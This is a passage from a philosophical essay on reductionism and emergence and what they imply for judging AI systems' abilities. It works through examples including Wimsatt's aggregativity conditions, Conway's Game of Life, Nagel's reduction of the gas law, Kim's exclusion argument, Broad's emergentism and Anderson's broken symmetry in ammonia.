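# Emergence and reductionism, and what they imply for judging what AI systems can do

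## The question and the terms it turns on

Reductionism and emergence are two ideas about how a whole relates to its parts. Reductionists hold that the parts, their arrangement and the laws they obey fix every fact about the whole and, in principle, explain it. Writers on emergence start from wholes such as ant colonies, markets and brains, which can do things that none of their parts can, and ask how far those abilities go beyond the parts. Philosophers were debating this long before computers existed, and the debate now matters for judging what an AI system can do, because the basic workings of these systems are fairly easy to state but their behaviour is not.

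In the everyday version of the dispute, one person says that a chatbot cannot really reason because it only predicts the next word, and another replies that a brain is only cells firing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, uses the name Justaism for remarks like the first ("GPT is justa next-token predictor"). The blogger Scott Alexander gives a version of the reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He relies on predictive coding, a theory from neuroscience that says the brain learns by trying to predict its next sensory input. If that is right, prediction shaped people too, and they can still do arithmetic.

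If a brain can think even though it is "only cells firing", then saying that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" does not rule out thought without some further premise. This argument does not show that chatbots reason.

### What "settles" can mean

Both remarks rely on a low-level description of a system, one that gives its smallest relevant parts and the rules they follow. The question is whether such a description settles what the whole system can do, and "settles" can mean three different things.

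The weakest claim is that the description fixes the facts, meaning that any system with the same parts, arranged the same way and following the same rules, must have the same abilities. A stronger claim is that someone could derive the facts from the description, given enough time and memory. The strongest is that anyone who knows the description already knows the facts.

A simple multiplication shows how the last two differ. The numbers 7,919 and 6,841 determine their product, and anyone with a pencil can derive it, but a person who has just read the two numbers does not yet know that it is 54,173,879.

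Philosophers usually state the claim about fixing in terms of supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines one set of properties as supervening on another when no two things can differ in the first without also differing in the second. Its example is a forgery that matches an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same size, weight and arrangement of colours as the original, so those properties supervene on the molecules. But the copy sells for much less and El Greco did not paint it, so price and authorship do not supervene on the molecules. They depend on the art market and on the painting's history.

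So a claim that the parts fix the whole is incomplete until someone says which parts, and where the system ends. In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (2006) complains that biologists and philosophers often draw the boundary too tightly, for instance when they treat fitness as a property of an organism, although it is a relation between the organism and its environment. It is easy to make the same mistake with a chatbot, since two identical networks can differ in what they can do if only one of them can use a calculator.

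Supervenience also doesn't guarantee that anyone could derive the high-level facts from the low-level ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that general facts supervene on particular ones, but Bertrand Russell pointed out that nobody can deduce a general fact from a list of particular facts, however long. Even a complete list of swans and their colours doesn't imply "all swans are white" without the further fact that the list is complete. The encyclopedia's entry *Emergent Properties* describes a much stronger claim, which the philosopher C. D. Broad made in 1925. He held that the parts of a whole and their arrangement completely determine certain of its properties, but that nobody could deduce those properties, even in theory, from full knowledge of the parts on their own or in other combinations. This is a form of strong emergence. Weak emergence is the milder idea that the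 high-level facts do follow from the low-level ones, but unexpectedly or only after someone works through the interactions.

Confusing the three claims leads to mistakes in both directions. One person sees that the rules determine everything the system does and concludes that it cannot surprise anyone. Another is surprised by what the system does and concludes that the rules cannot fully determine it. But surprise is evidence of how much the observer had worked out beforehand, and provides very little evidence about whether the parts determine the whole.

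### More than the sum of its parts

People who talk about emergence often say that a whole is more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt makes the phrase testable by working backwards, from the cases where a whole really is just a sum. He calls a property of a whole aggregative, relative to some way of dividing the whole into parts, if it meets four conditions:

1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping some of them for equivalent parts, leaves the property as it was.
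2. Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of it.
3. Taking the whole apart and regrouping the pieces leaves it as it was.
4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four conditions. A pile of bricks weighs the same after you shuffle it, split it in two and put it back together. Mass is the only example in Wimsatt's table that he counts as truly aggregative. Even volume fails, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and water did separately. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, fails the fourth condition because its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

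An electronic oscillator is a cleaner contrast. Connect a coil, a capacitor and a resistor in a closed loop with a voltage source, in the right way, and the current swings back and forth. None of the components does anything of the kind alone. If the resistance is small, the frequency is close to

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is the inductance of the coil and C the capacitance of the capacitor. A coil of one millihenry and a capacitor of one microfarad give about 5,000 swings a second. Lay the same components unconnected on a bench and their total mass is unchanged, but there is no frequency to measure.

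The oscillator is more than the sum of its parts by any ordinary standard, yet its behaviour follows from the parts by a one-line formula. Wimsatt considers this normal. He calls a property emergent when it fails one or more of the four conditions, which means that it depends on how the parts are organised, and he sees no conflict between that and a full explanation in terms of the parts. Saying that a whole is "nothing but" its parts is reasonable for mass, but for a circuit it leaves out the wiring, which largely determines how the circuit behaves.

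He also warns that properties can look aggregative when they are not, because people haven't checked the assumptions behind that appearance. For example, the total amplification of four amplifiers in a row is the product of their individual ratios, so their order makes no difference if each one is perfectly linear. If some are wired in parallel, it matters which goes where. Real amplifiers also miss very faint signals and run out of power on very strong ones, so their order matters even in a single line.

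### A complete set of rules: the Game of Life

Where organisation matters, tracking every part is usually hopeless, so scientists use coarse-graining, which replaces many small-scale details with a few summary variables that still predict the system's behaviour. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of a fluid. A molecular description needs the position and momentum of every particle, whereas fluid dynamics uses bulk quantities such as total mass and pressure. Economists likewise forecast recessions, imperfectly, from unemployment and interest rates without following each household. Krakauer and colleagues regard a compressed description that still predicts as the minimum requirement for any claim of emergence.

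The Game of Life shows all of this in a world small enough to check by hand. The mathematician John Conway invented it, and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, made it famous. It has no players. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each of them on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every tick all the cells change together, by these rules:

- A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it goes off.
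- A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise it stays off.

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes this as the entire physics of the Life world, a toy version of the determinism Laplace imagined for the real world. Anyone who knows the state of the grid at one tick can work out the next state exactly.

The pattern called the glider has five cells on (`#`). Here are four ticks of its history, always showing the same sixteen cells:

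```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

From tick 0 to tick 1, the cell at the top and the cell at the lower left turn off, because each has only one neighbour on. The other three have two or three and stay on. Two cells that were off, one at the left of the second row and one in the fourth row, have exactly three neighbours on, so they turn on. After three more ticks, the original shape reappears one cell further down and one further right. Because the rules are the same everywhere on the grid, the shape will keep repeating this movement as long as the space ahead of it is empty.

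The statement "the glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks" is true, even though the cells themselves have fixed places and only go on and off. None of the sixteen cells stays on through all five frames. The statement is also a coarse-graining in the exact sense. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the low-level description takes 10,000 on-or-off values at each tick. If the grid holds a single glider, four numbers are enough: its row, its column, its direction, and which of its four shapes it currently has.

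Predictions at this level take less computation but are less reliable. Dennett points out that they need a clause such as "provided nothing gets in the way", since stray cells can wreck a glider. He thinks the loss of reliability is often worth accepting, and imagines a pattern of trillions of cells that works as a computer playing chess against itself. An observer who recognised it could guess the next move by thinking about chess, instead of computing those trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

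Life shows how the three meanings of "settles" differ. The rules and the starting pattern fix everything a glider will do, so two grids alike in every cell cannot differ in their gliders. A person can also derive the glider's motion, as in the diagram. But a person can know the rules without knowing about gliders. Conway himself chose the rules carefully after long experiment, yet he wrongly conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and he offered $50 for a proof or a disproof. In November 1970 a group at MIT won the prize with a pattern that produces a new glider every 30 ticks, adding five cells each time, forever. Conway also did not know what became of one five-cell starting pattern, the R pentomino, though he had followed it for 460 ticks. Gardner reports that others ran it further on computers and found that it stabilizes after 1,103 ticks. Both questions could be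 answered with enough work, but some questions about Life have no general method of solution.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training consists of adjusting the weights. The basic account in Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, begins with tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up the model's fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one:

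P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for instance, the model might give "be" the highest probability.

Pretraining produces these probabilities from text and code, often trillions of words. At each position in the text, the training program computes a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for that token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody programs the rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model. Most current models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the network combine information from different tokens. For example, the network can connect "it" with "class" in "The student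 chose the class because it was easy".

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further on prompts paired with good responses, then adjust it towards the kinds of answer that people rank highly for being helpful, honest and harmless. Many developers also reward the model for reaching correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. After this training, "predicts the next word" still describes the form of the model's output, which is a probability for each possible next token, but it no longer describes everything the training selected for.

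To write an answer, the system picks a token using the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 rounds. The choice usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This is why Aaronson describes the process as sampling one path through a branching tree of possible continuations.

"It predicts the next word" is therefore a rather incomplete low-level description, like saying that the Game of Life turns cells on and off. A full description, comparable to Conway's rules and a starting pattern, would include all the model's weights (often many billions of numbers), the arithmetic that uses them, the input text and the random choices made along the way. Together these determine the output, and a computer calculates it from them every time someone uses a chatbot. But a person who read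 all those numbers would have almost no idea whether the model can translate Portuguese.

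## Reductionism: the view that parts and their laws fix everything

Reductionism is a view about why things are the way they are, and it leaves open how hard that is to find out. A reductionist can therefore accept that nobody learns what a language model can do by reading its weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* traces the word "reduce" to the Latin for "bring back". Someone who reduces heat to the motion of molecules still accepts that heat exists, but brings it back to something more basic, on which it wholly depends.

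### From molecules to the gas law

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of successful reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). In his account, a theory or a set of experimental laws is reduced when another theory, usually from a different field, explains it. Some reductions need no translation, such as that of Galileo's law of falling bodies to Newton's mechanics, because both use distances, times and accelerations. Reduction is puzzling when the higher-level laws contain a term that the deeper theory lacks. For example, thermodynamics uses "temperature", which the basic assumptions of mechanics do not mention.

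Nagel sets two conditions for these cases. The first, connectability, requires an extra assumption, which philosophers now call a bridge law, that links the missing word to the terms of the deeper theory. The second, derivability, requires that all the higher-level laws follow logically from the deeper theory and the bridge laws together.

His example is the law for an ideal gas, pV = kT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the absolute temperature and k a constant for the given quantity of gas. If you heat a sealed steel bottle of gas from 20°C to 80°C, the absolute temperature rises from 293 to 353 kelvin, so the pressure rises by about 20%. You can confirm this with a thermometer and a pressure gauge, without knowing anything about molecules.

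Now suppose that the gas consists of a vast number of tiny, perfectly elastic balls, which obey Newton's laws and exert forces only when they hit something. A simple textbook derivation then runs as follows:

1. A molecule of mass m bounces around in a cubical box of side L, moving towards one wall at speed u. Each hit reverses that motion and so gives the wall a momentum of 2mu. The hits come 2L/u apart, which makes the average force mu²/L.
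2. The wall has area L², so this molecule adds mu²/L³ to the pressure, which is mu²/V.
3. Molecules move in all directions alike, so u² is on average a third of v², the square of the full speed. Adding up N molecules gives pV = Nmv²/3, with v² now standing for the average.
4. The kinetic energy of a molecule is ½mv². If E is the total for all the molecules, then pV = 2E/3.

Step 3 needs a statistical assumption about how the molecules' positions and velocities are spread, in addition to Newton's laws. The steps so far also don't include temperature, so deriving the gas law requires the bridge law 2E/3 = kT, which makes the temperature proportional to the average kinetic energy of a molecule. In the steel bottle, that energy has also gone up by about 20%.

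Nagel thinks this bridge between temperature and the molecules' energy cannot be true just by the meanings of the words, because people who say their milk is at 10°C are not talking about molecules and may know nothing about them. It might be a convention or a physical hypothesis, depending on how one sets out the theory. If the theory connects to experiments only through temperature, nothing can test the bridge and it works as a definition. But if physicists can calculate the molecules' energy from other measurements, such as the viscosity of the gas, they can check whether that energy is proportional to the temperature.

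Nagel argues that physicists cannot avoid the extra assumption by defining temperature as molecular energy. The word would then have a new meaning, and they would have derived a sentence that only looks like the old gas law. They would still need grounds for thinking that a thermometer measures this energy.

Words such as "understands" and "plans" don't appear in a description of a model's weights and arithmetic either, so no calculation from that description can show whether the model understands Portuguese until someone says what would count as understanding. Much of the argument over chatbots seems to be about what should count.

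Nagel admits that deriving a single law with a bridge made for the purpose would not impress many physicists. Physicists accepted the reduction of heat because the same few assumptions connected many laws that had seemed unrelated, led to new ones, and improved the old ones for gases that are not ideal. Chemistry had also given independent support to the idea of molecules.

Even the best examples don't fit the model perfectly. Palacios explains in *Intertheory Relations in Physics* that Newton's theory strictly contradicts Galileo's law, which says that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, the rate increases as the body nears the Earth's centre. The increase is only about 0.003% over a fall of 100 metres, but a law that is even slightly wrong by Newton's theory cannot be strictly deduced from it. Nagel later allowed approximations among the assumptions. The philosopher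 Kenneth Schaffner proposed that the deeper theory should yield a corrected version of the old law, close enough to the original to explain why it had worked so well. This seems a fair repair, and it matches what physicists do.

A harder problem is multiple realisability, which means that different low-level arrangements can produce the same high-level property. Humans and octopuses may both feel pain although their brains are very different, so there may be no single brain property for a bridge law to link to pain. Palacios reports that some philosophers raise the same worry about temperature, and that defenders of Nagel deny that it blocks reduction. One could write a separate bridge law for each kind of system. This would fully explain pain in each human and each octopus, though it might remain unclear what the two have in common.

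### Asking "why" all the way down

Nagel's model describes single reductions. The physicist Steven Weinberg made a claim about all of them together in *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony* (1987). He had been defending a proposed $4.4 billion particle accelerator and wanted to explain in what sense particle physics is more fundamental than other sciences. He argued that scientific generalisations explain one another and that these explanations have a direction. Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, for example, even though Kepler's came first. If you start anywhere in science and keep asking why, he says, you sooner or later reach the level of the very small.

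Weinberg gives a chain of this kind in The New York Review of Books (1995). Living things are so well adapted because of heredity and natural selection. Heredity works as it does because of genes, and genes work as they do because of the structure of DNA, which a large enough computer could in principle derive from the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Weinberg allows for historical accidents, such as the size of the Earth's orbit, but he holds that no science has principles that stand entirely on their own, and he concludes that "there is no life force."

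The claim that arrows of explanation converge on a common source is a substantial one about nature, because they could have led to many separate sources or gone round in circles. Weinberg points out that even Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger, two founders of quantum mechanics, thought the physics of their day was inadequate for understanding life. The historical record of such gaps closing is strong evidence for convergence, but not proof.

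Weinberg concedes that the fundamental laws are often hard to use in practice. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and he asks how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in it. A weather forecaster does better to think about cold fronts. He also admits that "explains" often means only "explains in principle", and that he isn't sure what that means. In 1987 nobody even had a method for using the theory of the forces inside a uranium nucleus to calculate how the nucleus splits, yet most physicists were convinced that the theory explained the splitting.

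Weinberg also separates two doctrines that most people treat as one. "Petty" reductionism says that things behave as they do because of their constituents, as a diamond is hard because its carbon atoms fit together neatly. "Grand" reductionism traces everything to simple universal laws. He thinks only the grand kind is worth defending fiercely, since Einstein explained Newton's theory of gravity with a new principle and not by finding smaller parts. Arguments about ant colonies or computer programs, though, are usually about the petty kind.

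The physicist Philip Anderson testified against the accelerator, but he disagreed with Weinberg about less than his testimony suggests. In a review of *Facing Up*, a collection of Weinberg's essays, Anderson (2002) agreed with 99% of Weinberg's opinions and called the other 1% central to the book. Anderson accepted that everything obeys simple laws but denied that this lets anyone reconstruct the world from those laws.

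Weinberg is least confident about consciousness. He discusses the philosopher Mary Midgley's example of George, a man who has just come home from prison, and doesn't see how anyone else could ever know how it feels to be George. But he readily believes that science could one day explain all of George's behaviour, including what George says about his feelings. If an ability is a matter of what a system can do, it is closer to George's behaviour than to his feelings, so this doubt is less of a concern for abilities.

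### Whether higher-level causes do any work

Weinberg is content to say that mind emerges from biology, provided that deeper laws explain it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that this sort of compromise is unstable. If the physics is enough to produce every physical effect, a separate higher-level cause has nothing left to do. Suppose that Ann is thirsty and reaches for a glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the five premises of Kim's argument, which in her case are:

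1. Ann's thirst depends on the state of her brain, and that brain state is enough to guarantee it.
2. The thirst is real.
3. The thirst causes things, such as her reaching.
4. The thirst is distinct from the brain state.
5. Every physical effect has a sufficient cause that is purely physical.

Her arm's movement is a physical effect, so by premise 5 it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state. By premise 3 the thirst causes it too, and by premises 2 and 4 the thirst is real and separate. The movement therefore has two complete causes, like a window broken by two stones at the same instant. That can happen occasionally, but here it would happen every time anyone did anything for a reason. The problem remains even if the thirst causes only another mental state, such as a decision, because the decision depends on a brain state of its own, which the earlier brain state is already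 enough to cause.

Kim concludes that premise 4 is false and that the thirst is the brain state. Epiphenomenalists instead drop premise 3, holding that thirst accompanies the reaching but does not help cause it. Eliminativists drop premise 2, and many believers in strong emergence reject premise 5. The argument also applies beyond minds. If a chess program's threat to the queen takes the place of the thirst, and voltages in a chip take the place of the brain state, the threat also appears to cause nothing.

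The best-known reply disputes the assumption that the two causes compete. The philosopher Stephen Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* begins with a case where causes do compete. A boy in a Ray Bradbury novel points at the courthouse clock and believes he is making it strike. He is wrong, because the clockwork already guarantees the sound. But the same reasoning would imply that the boy's decision to point has no effect on his finger, since his brain and muscles already guarantee the movement. Yablo thinks the reasoning fails there because the decision and its physical basis are too closely related to compete. He compares them to being red and being crimson. If a patch's being crimson is enough to make a trained pigeon peck, nobody would conclude that its being red made no difference.

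He then offers a test for choosing the level at which to state a cause. The stated cause should contain enough to produce the effect, but no detail the effect doesn't depend on. One factor *screens off* another from an effect if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. A cause should screen off any more detailed condition that includes it, and it should not be screened off by any less detailed condition it includes.

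A pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet square. "Scarlet" is too specific to describe the cause, since the pigeon would still have pecked at another shade of red, and "coloured" is too vague, since it would not have pecked at a green square. "Red" is the right level. Similarly, if Ann would still have reached for the glass had slightly different neurons realised her thirst, her thirst is a better candidate for the cause than the exact firing pattern. Dennett's imagined chess computer in the Game of Life would also have made the same move if a different arrangement of cells had run the same program.

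Yablo borrows another example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. A huge variety of brain states would count as wanting that, and Quine doubts that any manageable anatomical description could pick them all out, even for someone who knew everything about cats. The desire groups together states that have no common name in anatomy, and the jump depends on the cat being in one of those states.

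This reply is weakest in its comparison with colour. Scarlet is clearly a way of being red, but it is much less clear that a pattern of firing neurons is a way of being thirsty. In *Determination and mental causation* (1997), the philosopher Sara Worley argues that, on two common theories of the mind, mental and physical properties are not related as red is to scarlet. If she is right, Yablo needs some other close relation between them to support his reply. The pigeon example still shows that a detailed cause can be sufficient without making a less detailed one irrelevant, so Kim's argument needs a reason to think that thirst is more like the boy on the cupola than like the colour red.

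The outcome of this dispute matters less for questions about ability than one might expect, because Kim and Yablo can agree that the brain state is enough to make Ann reach. They disagree about whether her thirst also counts as a cause. So someone who says "it was only voltages" about a chess program's move has not yet contradicted someone who says the program saw a threat to its queen.

### "It is emergent" as an explanation

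Another reductionist complaint is that the word "emergence" explains nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, made this argument in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. Emergence is usually defined as high-level behaviour arising from many interacting low-level elements. By that definition, everything bigger than a quark is emergent, so we learn almost nothing about a market crash by calling it emergent. Learning that intelligence is emergent likewise doesn't let us make any new predictions about minds. Yudkowsky suggests replacing "emergent" with "magical" in such sentences and checking whether any knowledge has been lost.

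He doesn't object to the verb "emerges from," which could be replaced by "arises from." He accepts the sentence "Chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms" when a specific model follows, in this case quantum electrodynamics, because people can then judge the model on its merits.

Many readers have replied that the word "emergent" does exclude something. A traffic jam may be caused by a ten-car pile-up, or it may form on an open road because each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead. Calling the second jam emergent tells you not to look for a pile-up. Similarly, calling a market's order emergent denies that a planner sets the prices. This is a good answer to the claim that the word is empty, and Wimsatt's four conditions provide another, since by his definition mass is not emergent. But it doesn't answer most of Yudkowsky's criticism. Ruling out a pile-up is useful, but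 predicting when the next jam will form still requires a model of how drivers brake.

Other critics say that Yudkowsky attacked a careless use of "emergent" that serious researchers avoid. They say these researchers use the word to mark a subject for study, not to explain it. To the extent that this is true, the researchers and Yudkowsky agree.

A more ambitious defence, from 2025, is that recognising emergence does help with prediction, because similar patterns turn up in very different materials. Eyes have evolved independently more than 20 times, and a slime mould searching for food can grow a network much like the Tokyo railway system. Someone who notices the resemblance can apply questions about one case to the other. That is a benefit of high-level description, but the prediction comes from what the cases share, which for slime moulds and railways is the need to connect scattered points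 efficiently. A model of that problem is the kind of thing Yudkowsky asks for, and it works equally well without the word "emergent".

His test is useful for claims about AI. The claim that "reasoning is an emergent ability of large models" does not specify which models will have it or which problems they will solve. An experiment could refute a more specific claim, such as that reasoning emerges from a certain kind of training at a certain scale.

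### What reductionism implies about ability

A reductionist must accept that two physically identical systems in identical surroundings can do the same things, or have the same chances of success if the laws of nature involve chance. The surroundings have to match because tools such as calculators also affect what a system can do.

Unlike the authorship of a painting, ability therefore carries over to a perfect copy. A perfect copy of a chess grandmaster, assembled a minute ago, would play grandmaster chess without having had a lesson. History affects what a system can do now only through the traces it has left in the system or its surroundings. So how a language model was trained is evidence about its abilities, sometimes very good evidence, but what the model can do depends on the traces that training left.

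Knowing a system's parts and their laws isn't enough to infer its abilities directly. A low-level description doesn't contain the terms for most abilities, so we also need Nagel's bridge laws to connect the two. Even a complete simulation, like Weinberg's mountain of computer tape, has to be interpreted by someone who knows what to look for.

Reductionism also doesn't support the argument that a whole can't do something because none of its parts can. A single molecule has no temperature, yet a well-known reduction in physics explains how a gas made of such molecules has one. A reductionist who accepts that explanation can't deny that a network understands Portuguese merely because no single unit in it does.

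Under reductionism, two systems can't differ in ability unless they also differ physically. A reductionist who says that a brain can reason and a computer can't therefore has to identify a physical difference between them and show that reasoning depends on it. It's easy to find a difference, since brains are alive and chips are not, but showing that this difference matters to reasoning requires evidence about reasoning as well as about cells and chips.

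## Emergence in its strong and weak forms

Strong emergence, the older idea, differs from weak emergence in whether anyone could, even in principle, deduce the high-level facts from the low-level ones.

### Mill, Broad and the chemistry of their day

The idea of strong emergence grew out of John Stuart Mill's chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, from his *System of Logic* (1843). Mill noticed that the effects of some causes add up. If one force would move a resting boat three metres east and another would move it four metres north in the same time, both together move it three metres east and four metres north. Chemistry seemed different. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the taste of acetic acid plus the taste of lead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill called laws homopathic where effects add up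 and heteropathic where they don't. He thought that living things also obey heteropathic laws, and that these laws supplement the basic laws of physics without replacing them.

Strong emergence requires more than a whole that differs from the sum of its parts. The current in Wimsatt's oscillator isn't the sum of what the coil and the capacitor do separately, yet a one-line formula predicts its frequency. Strong emergence also requires that no such formula could exist, a claim C. D. Broad made in *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925).

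Broad's definition is bold because it says that even full knowledge of how the parts behave in other combinations would not be enough to predict how the whole behaves. Studying a single magnet won't show how magnets attract, but someone who has studied pairs of magnets might well predict what three will do. Broad held that for some wholes even this kind of extrapolation must fail. Chemists would then need "trans-ordinal" laws, which connect one level of nature to the next and which only experiment can reveal. He admitted that the opposite view, which he called mechanism, is attractively tidy.

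His examples came largely from chemistry. He thought nobody could deduce the outcome of a chemical reaction from knowledge of the ingredients, and he pointed out that table salt is edible although its components are toxic. The paths of colliding billiard balls, by contrast, were not emergent, because they follow from the laws of motion and the starting positions. He also imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers and the ability to see atoms. As Closer to Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors* recounts, the archangel could deduce the microscopic structure of ammonia but not its smell. The salt example concerns how a substance behaves, which physics soon made great progress in explaining, while the ammonia example concerns what someone experiences.

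In 1927 the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the same quantum mechanics that governs a single atom to two hydrogen atoms, a system of two protons and two electrons. They calculated, approximately, that the total energy is lowest when the protons sit a certain distance apart. The atoms therefore stay together, and this is the chemical bond in hydrogen gas. Heitler and London had deduced a property of a chemical whole from laws known from simpler systems, which Broad had thought impossible, and they needed no special law of bonding to do it.

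The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that advances of this kind brought down British emergentism, the tradition from Mill to Broad. He thought the emergentists had made no philosophical mistake. Their hypothesis, that new forces appear when matter is arranged in certain ways, was coherent, but science found no such forces.

*The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (Hilbert and Sartenaer, 2025) disputes this history. It shows that philosophers attacked the doctrine from the start. Some asked why Broad thought people could know the laws of motion in advance but not the laws of chemistry, when both seem to rest on experience. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that emergent properties either depend on the parts so completely that they add nothing, or are so independent that the view becomes dualism. Many scientists, however, welcomed quantum mechanics as support for emergence.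 Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biologists must accept life as an elementary fact with no explanation. Hilbert and Sartenaer found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism.

They explain convincingly why philosophers lost interest. But they choose not to contest McLaughlin's other claim, that this kind of emergentism is false, and the hydrogen calculation is evidence against Broad's view, regardless of what people thought of the calculation in 1930.

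### Consciousness and the main objection

Broad's point about smell has held up better. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, also defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent if it cannot be deduced even in principle, and thinks consciousness is the only clear case. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. If both claims are right, the physical facts do not imply the facts about consciousness.

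Chalmers nevertheless believes that copying a person's brain state would copy the person's experience. So in his view consciousness supervenes on the brain in our world, but only because of additional fundamental laws that link physical states to experiences. He sees no need for such laws outside consciousness. A being with unlimited powers of deduction, given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness, could work out chemistry, biology and economics.

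Many philosophers reject his first step. They reply that the scientist may lack only an ability, or a new way of thinking about a familiar fact, rather than a further fact. They also doubt that being able to imagine a world shows that it is possible.

The main objection to strong emergence in general comes from physics. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, point out that an accurate theory of the parts makes predictions about any collection of them, including a brain. If those predictions are correct, the whole does nothing that the theory leaves out, and if they are wrong, the theory was wrong or incomplete. A correct theory of the parts therefore leaves little room for new behaviour in the whole, and Kim's exclusion argument raises the same difficulty. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, adds that irreducible powers of wholes are "uncomfortably like magic", and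 that their defenders kept citing the same few papers, which were by then about 25 years old.

This objection is much stronger against new behaviour than against new qualities, and Chalmers separates the two. If consciousness is a new quality with no physical effects, every electron in the brain can move exactly as physics predicts. A serious drawback of this view is that pain would play no part in making anyone wince. Chalmers is undecided about whether consciousness has effects of its own. He suggests that if any whole does influence its parts in this way, it most likely happens in quantum measurement, since on some interpretations measurement follows a special law.

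Suppose the Game of Life followed Conway's rules, except that a glider vanished whenever the grid contained exactly 100 gliders. This would be strongly emergent behaviour. Someone who had studied only small patterns would predict perfectly until the hundredth glider appeared. *Toy Models of Top Down Causation* (Kent, 2020) uses cellular automata, the family of grid systems that includes Life, to build probabilistic models in which higher-level structures have effects of this general sort. One could always rewrite the exception as a very complicated rule about cells, as Chalmers notes of such cases, but the simple rules would still be incomplete. Strongly emergent behaviour is therefore a coherent possibility, but it lacks evidence.

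### Why a computer's outputs don't need it

A digital computer is an especially unpromising place to look for strongly emergent behaviour. Its designers make each circuit treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so that small physical disturbances don't matter. At each step the program fixes the next state and the output from the current state and any input:

next state = F(current state, input)

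output = G(current state, input)

The output after a million steps follows from applying F a million times. A second computer with different chips will produce the same output if it runs the same steps on the same inputs, including any random numbers the program uses.

If a new high-level force changed an output, the result would differ from the one F and G specify, and engineers could discover this by repeating the steps on another machine. Computers do occasionally produce wrong outputs, for instance when a cosmic ray flips a bit, but ordinary physics explains those faults.

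This applies equally to neural networks. Chalmers lists them with the Game of Life among systems whose high-level behaviour is deducible from the low-level facts, "perhaps with great difficulty". If a language model unexpectedly solves a problem, the solution was already a consequence of the program, the weights and the input. Its developers have learned something about those consequences, and they have no reason to look for a new law of nature. The lack of a new law doesn't count against the ability, just as it doesn't count against a calculator's ability to multiply. Whether running the program involves any experience is a separate question. Someone who believes in emergent qualities without emergent behaviour could answer it either way and still expect the same outputs.

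### Knowing the laws and rebuilding the world

Even if strong emergence plays no part in most of science, the basic laws may not be enough for understanding everything else. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) doubted that anyone could rebuild the world from its laws. He based this on cases of broken symmetry, in which an object lacks a symmetry that the laws governing it have, and one of these cases begins with ammonia.

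An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with three hydrogen atoms at the base and a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen is slightly negative and the hydrogens are slightly positive, so the molecule ought to have an electric dipole moment (a negative end and a positive end). This puzzled Anderson as a student, because his professor was proving that no stationary state (one that doesn't change over time) can have a dipole moment.

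Both turned out to be right. By quantum tunnelling the nitrogen atom can slip through the triangle of hydrogens, which turns the pyramid inside out. This happens about 30 billion times a second, so neither the upright pyramid U nor the inverted pyramid D is stationary. A stationary state has to combine them equally, for example as

(U + D) / √2

A measurement on this state is equally likely to find either pyramid. If U has a dipole moment of d, then D has −d, and the average is d/2 − d/2 = 0. The relevant laws are symmetric between the two orientations, and so is the stationary state.

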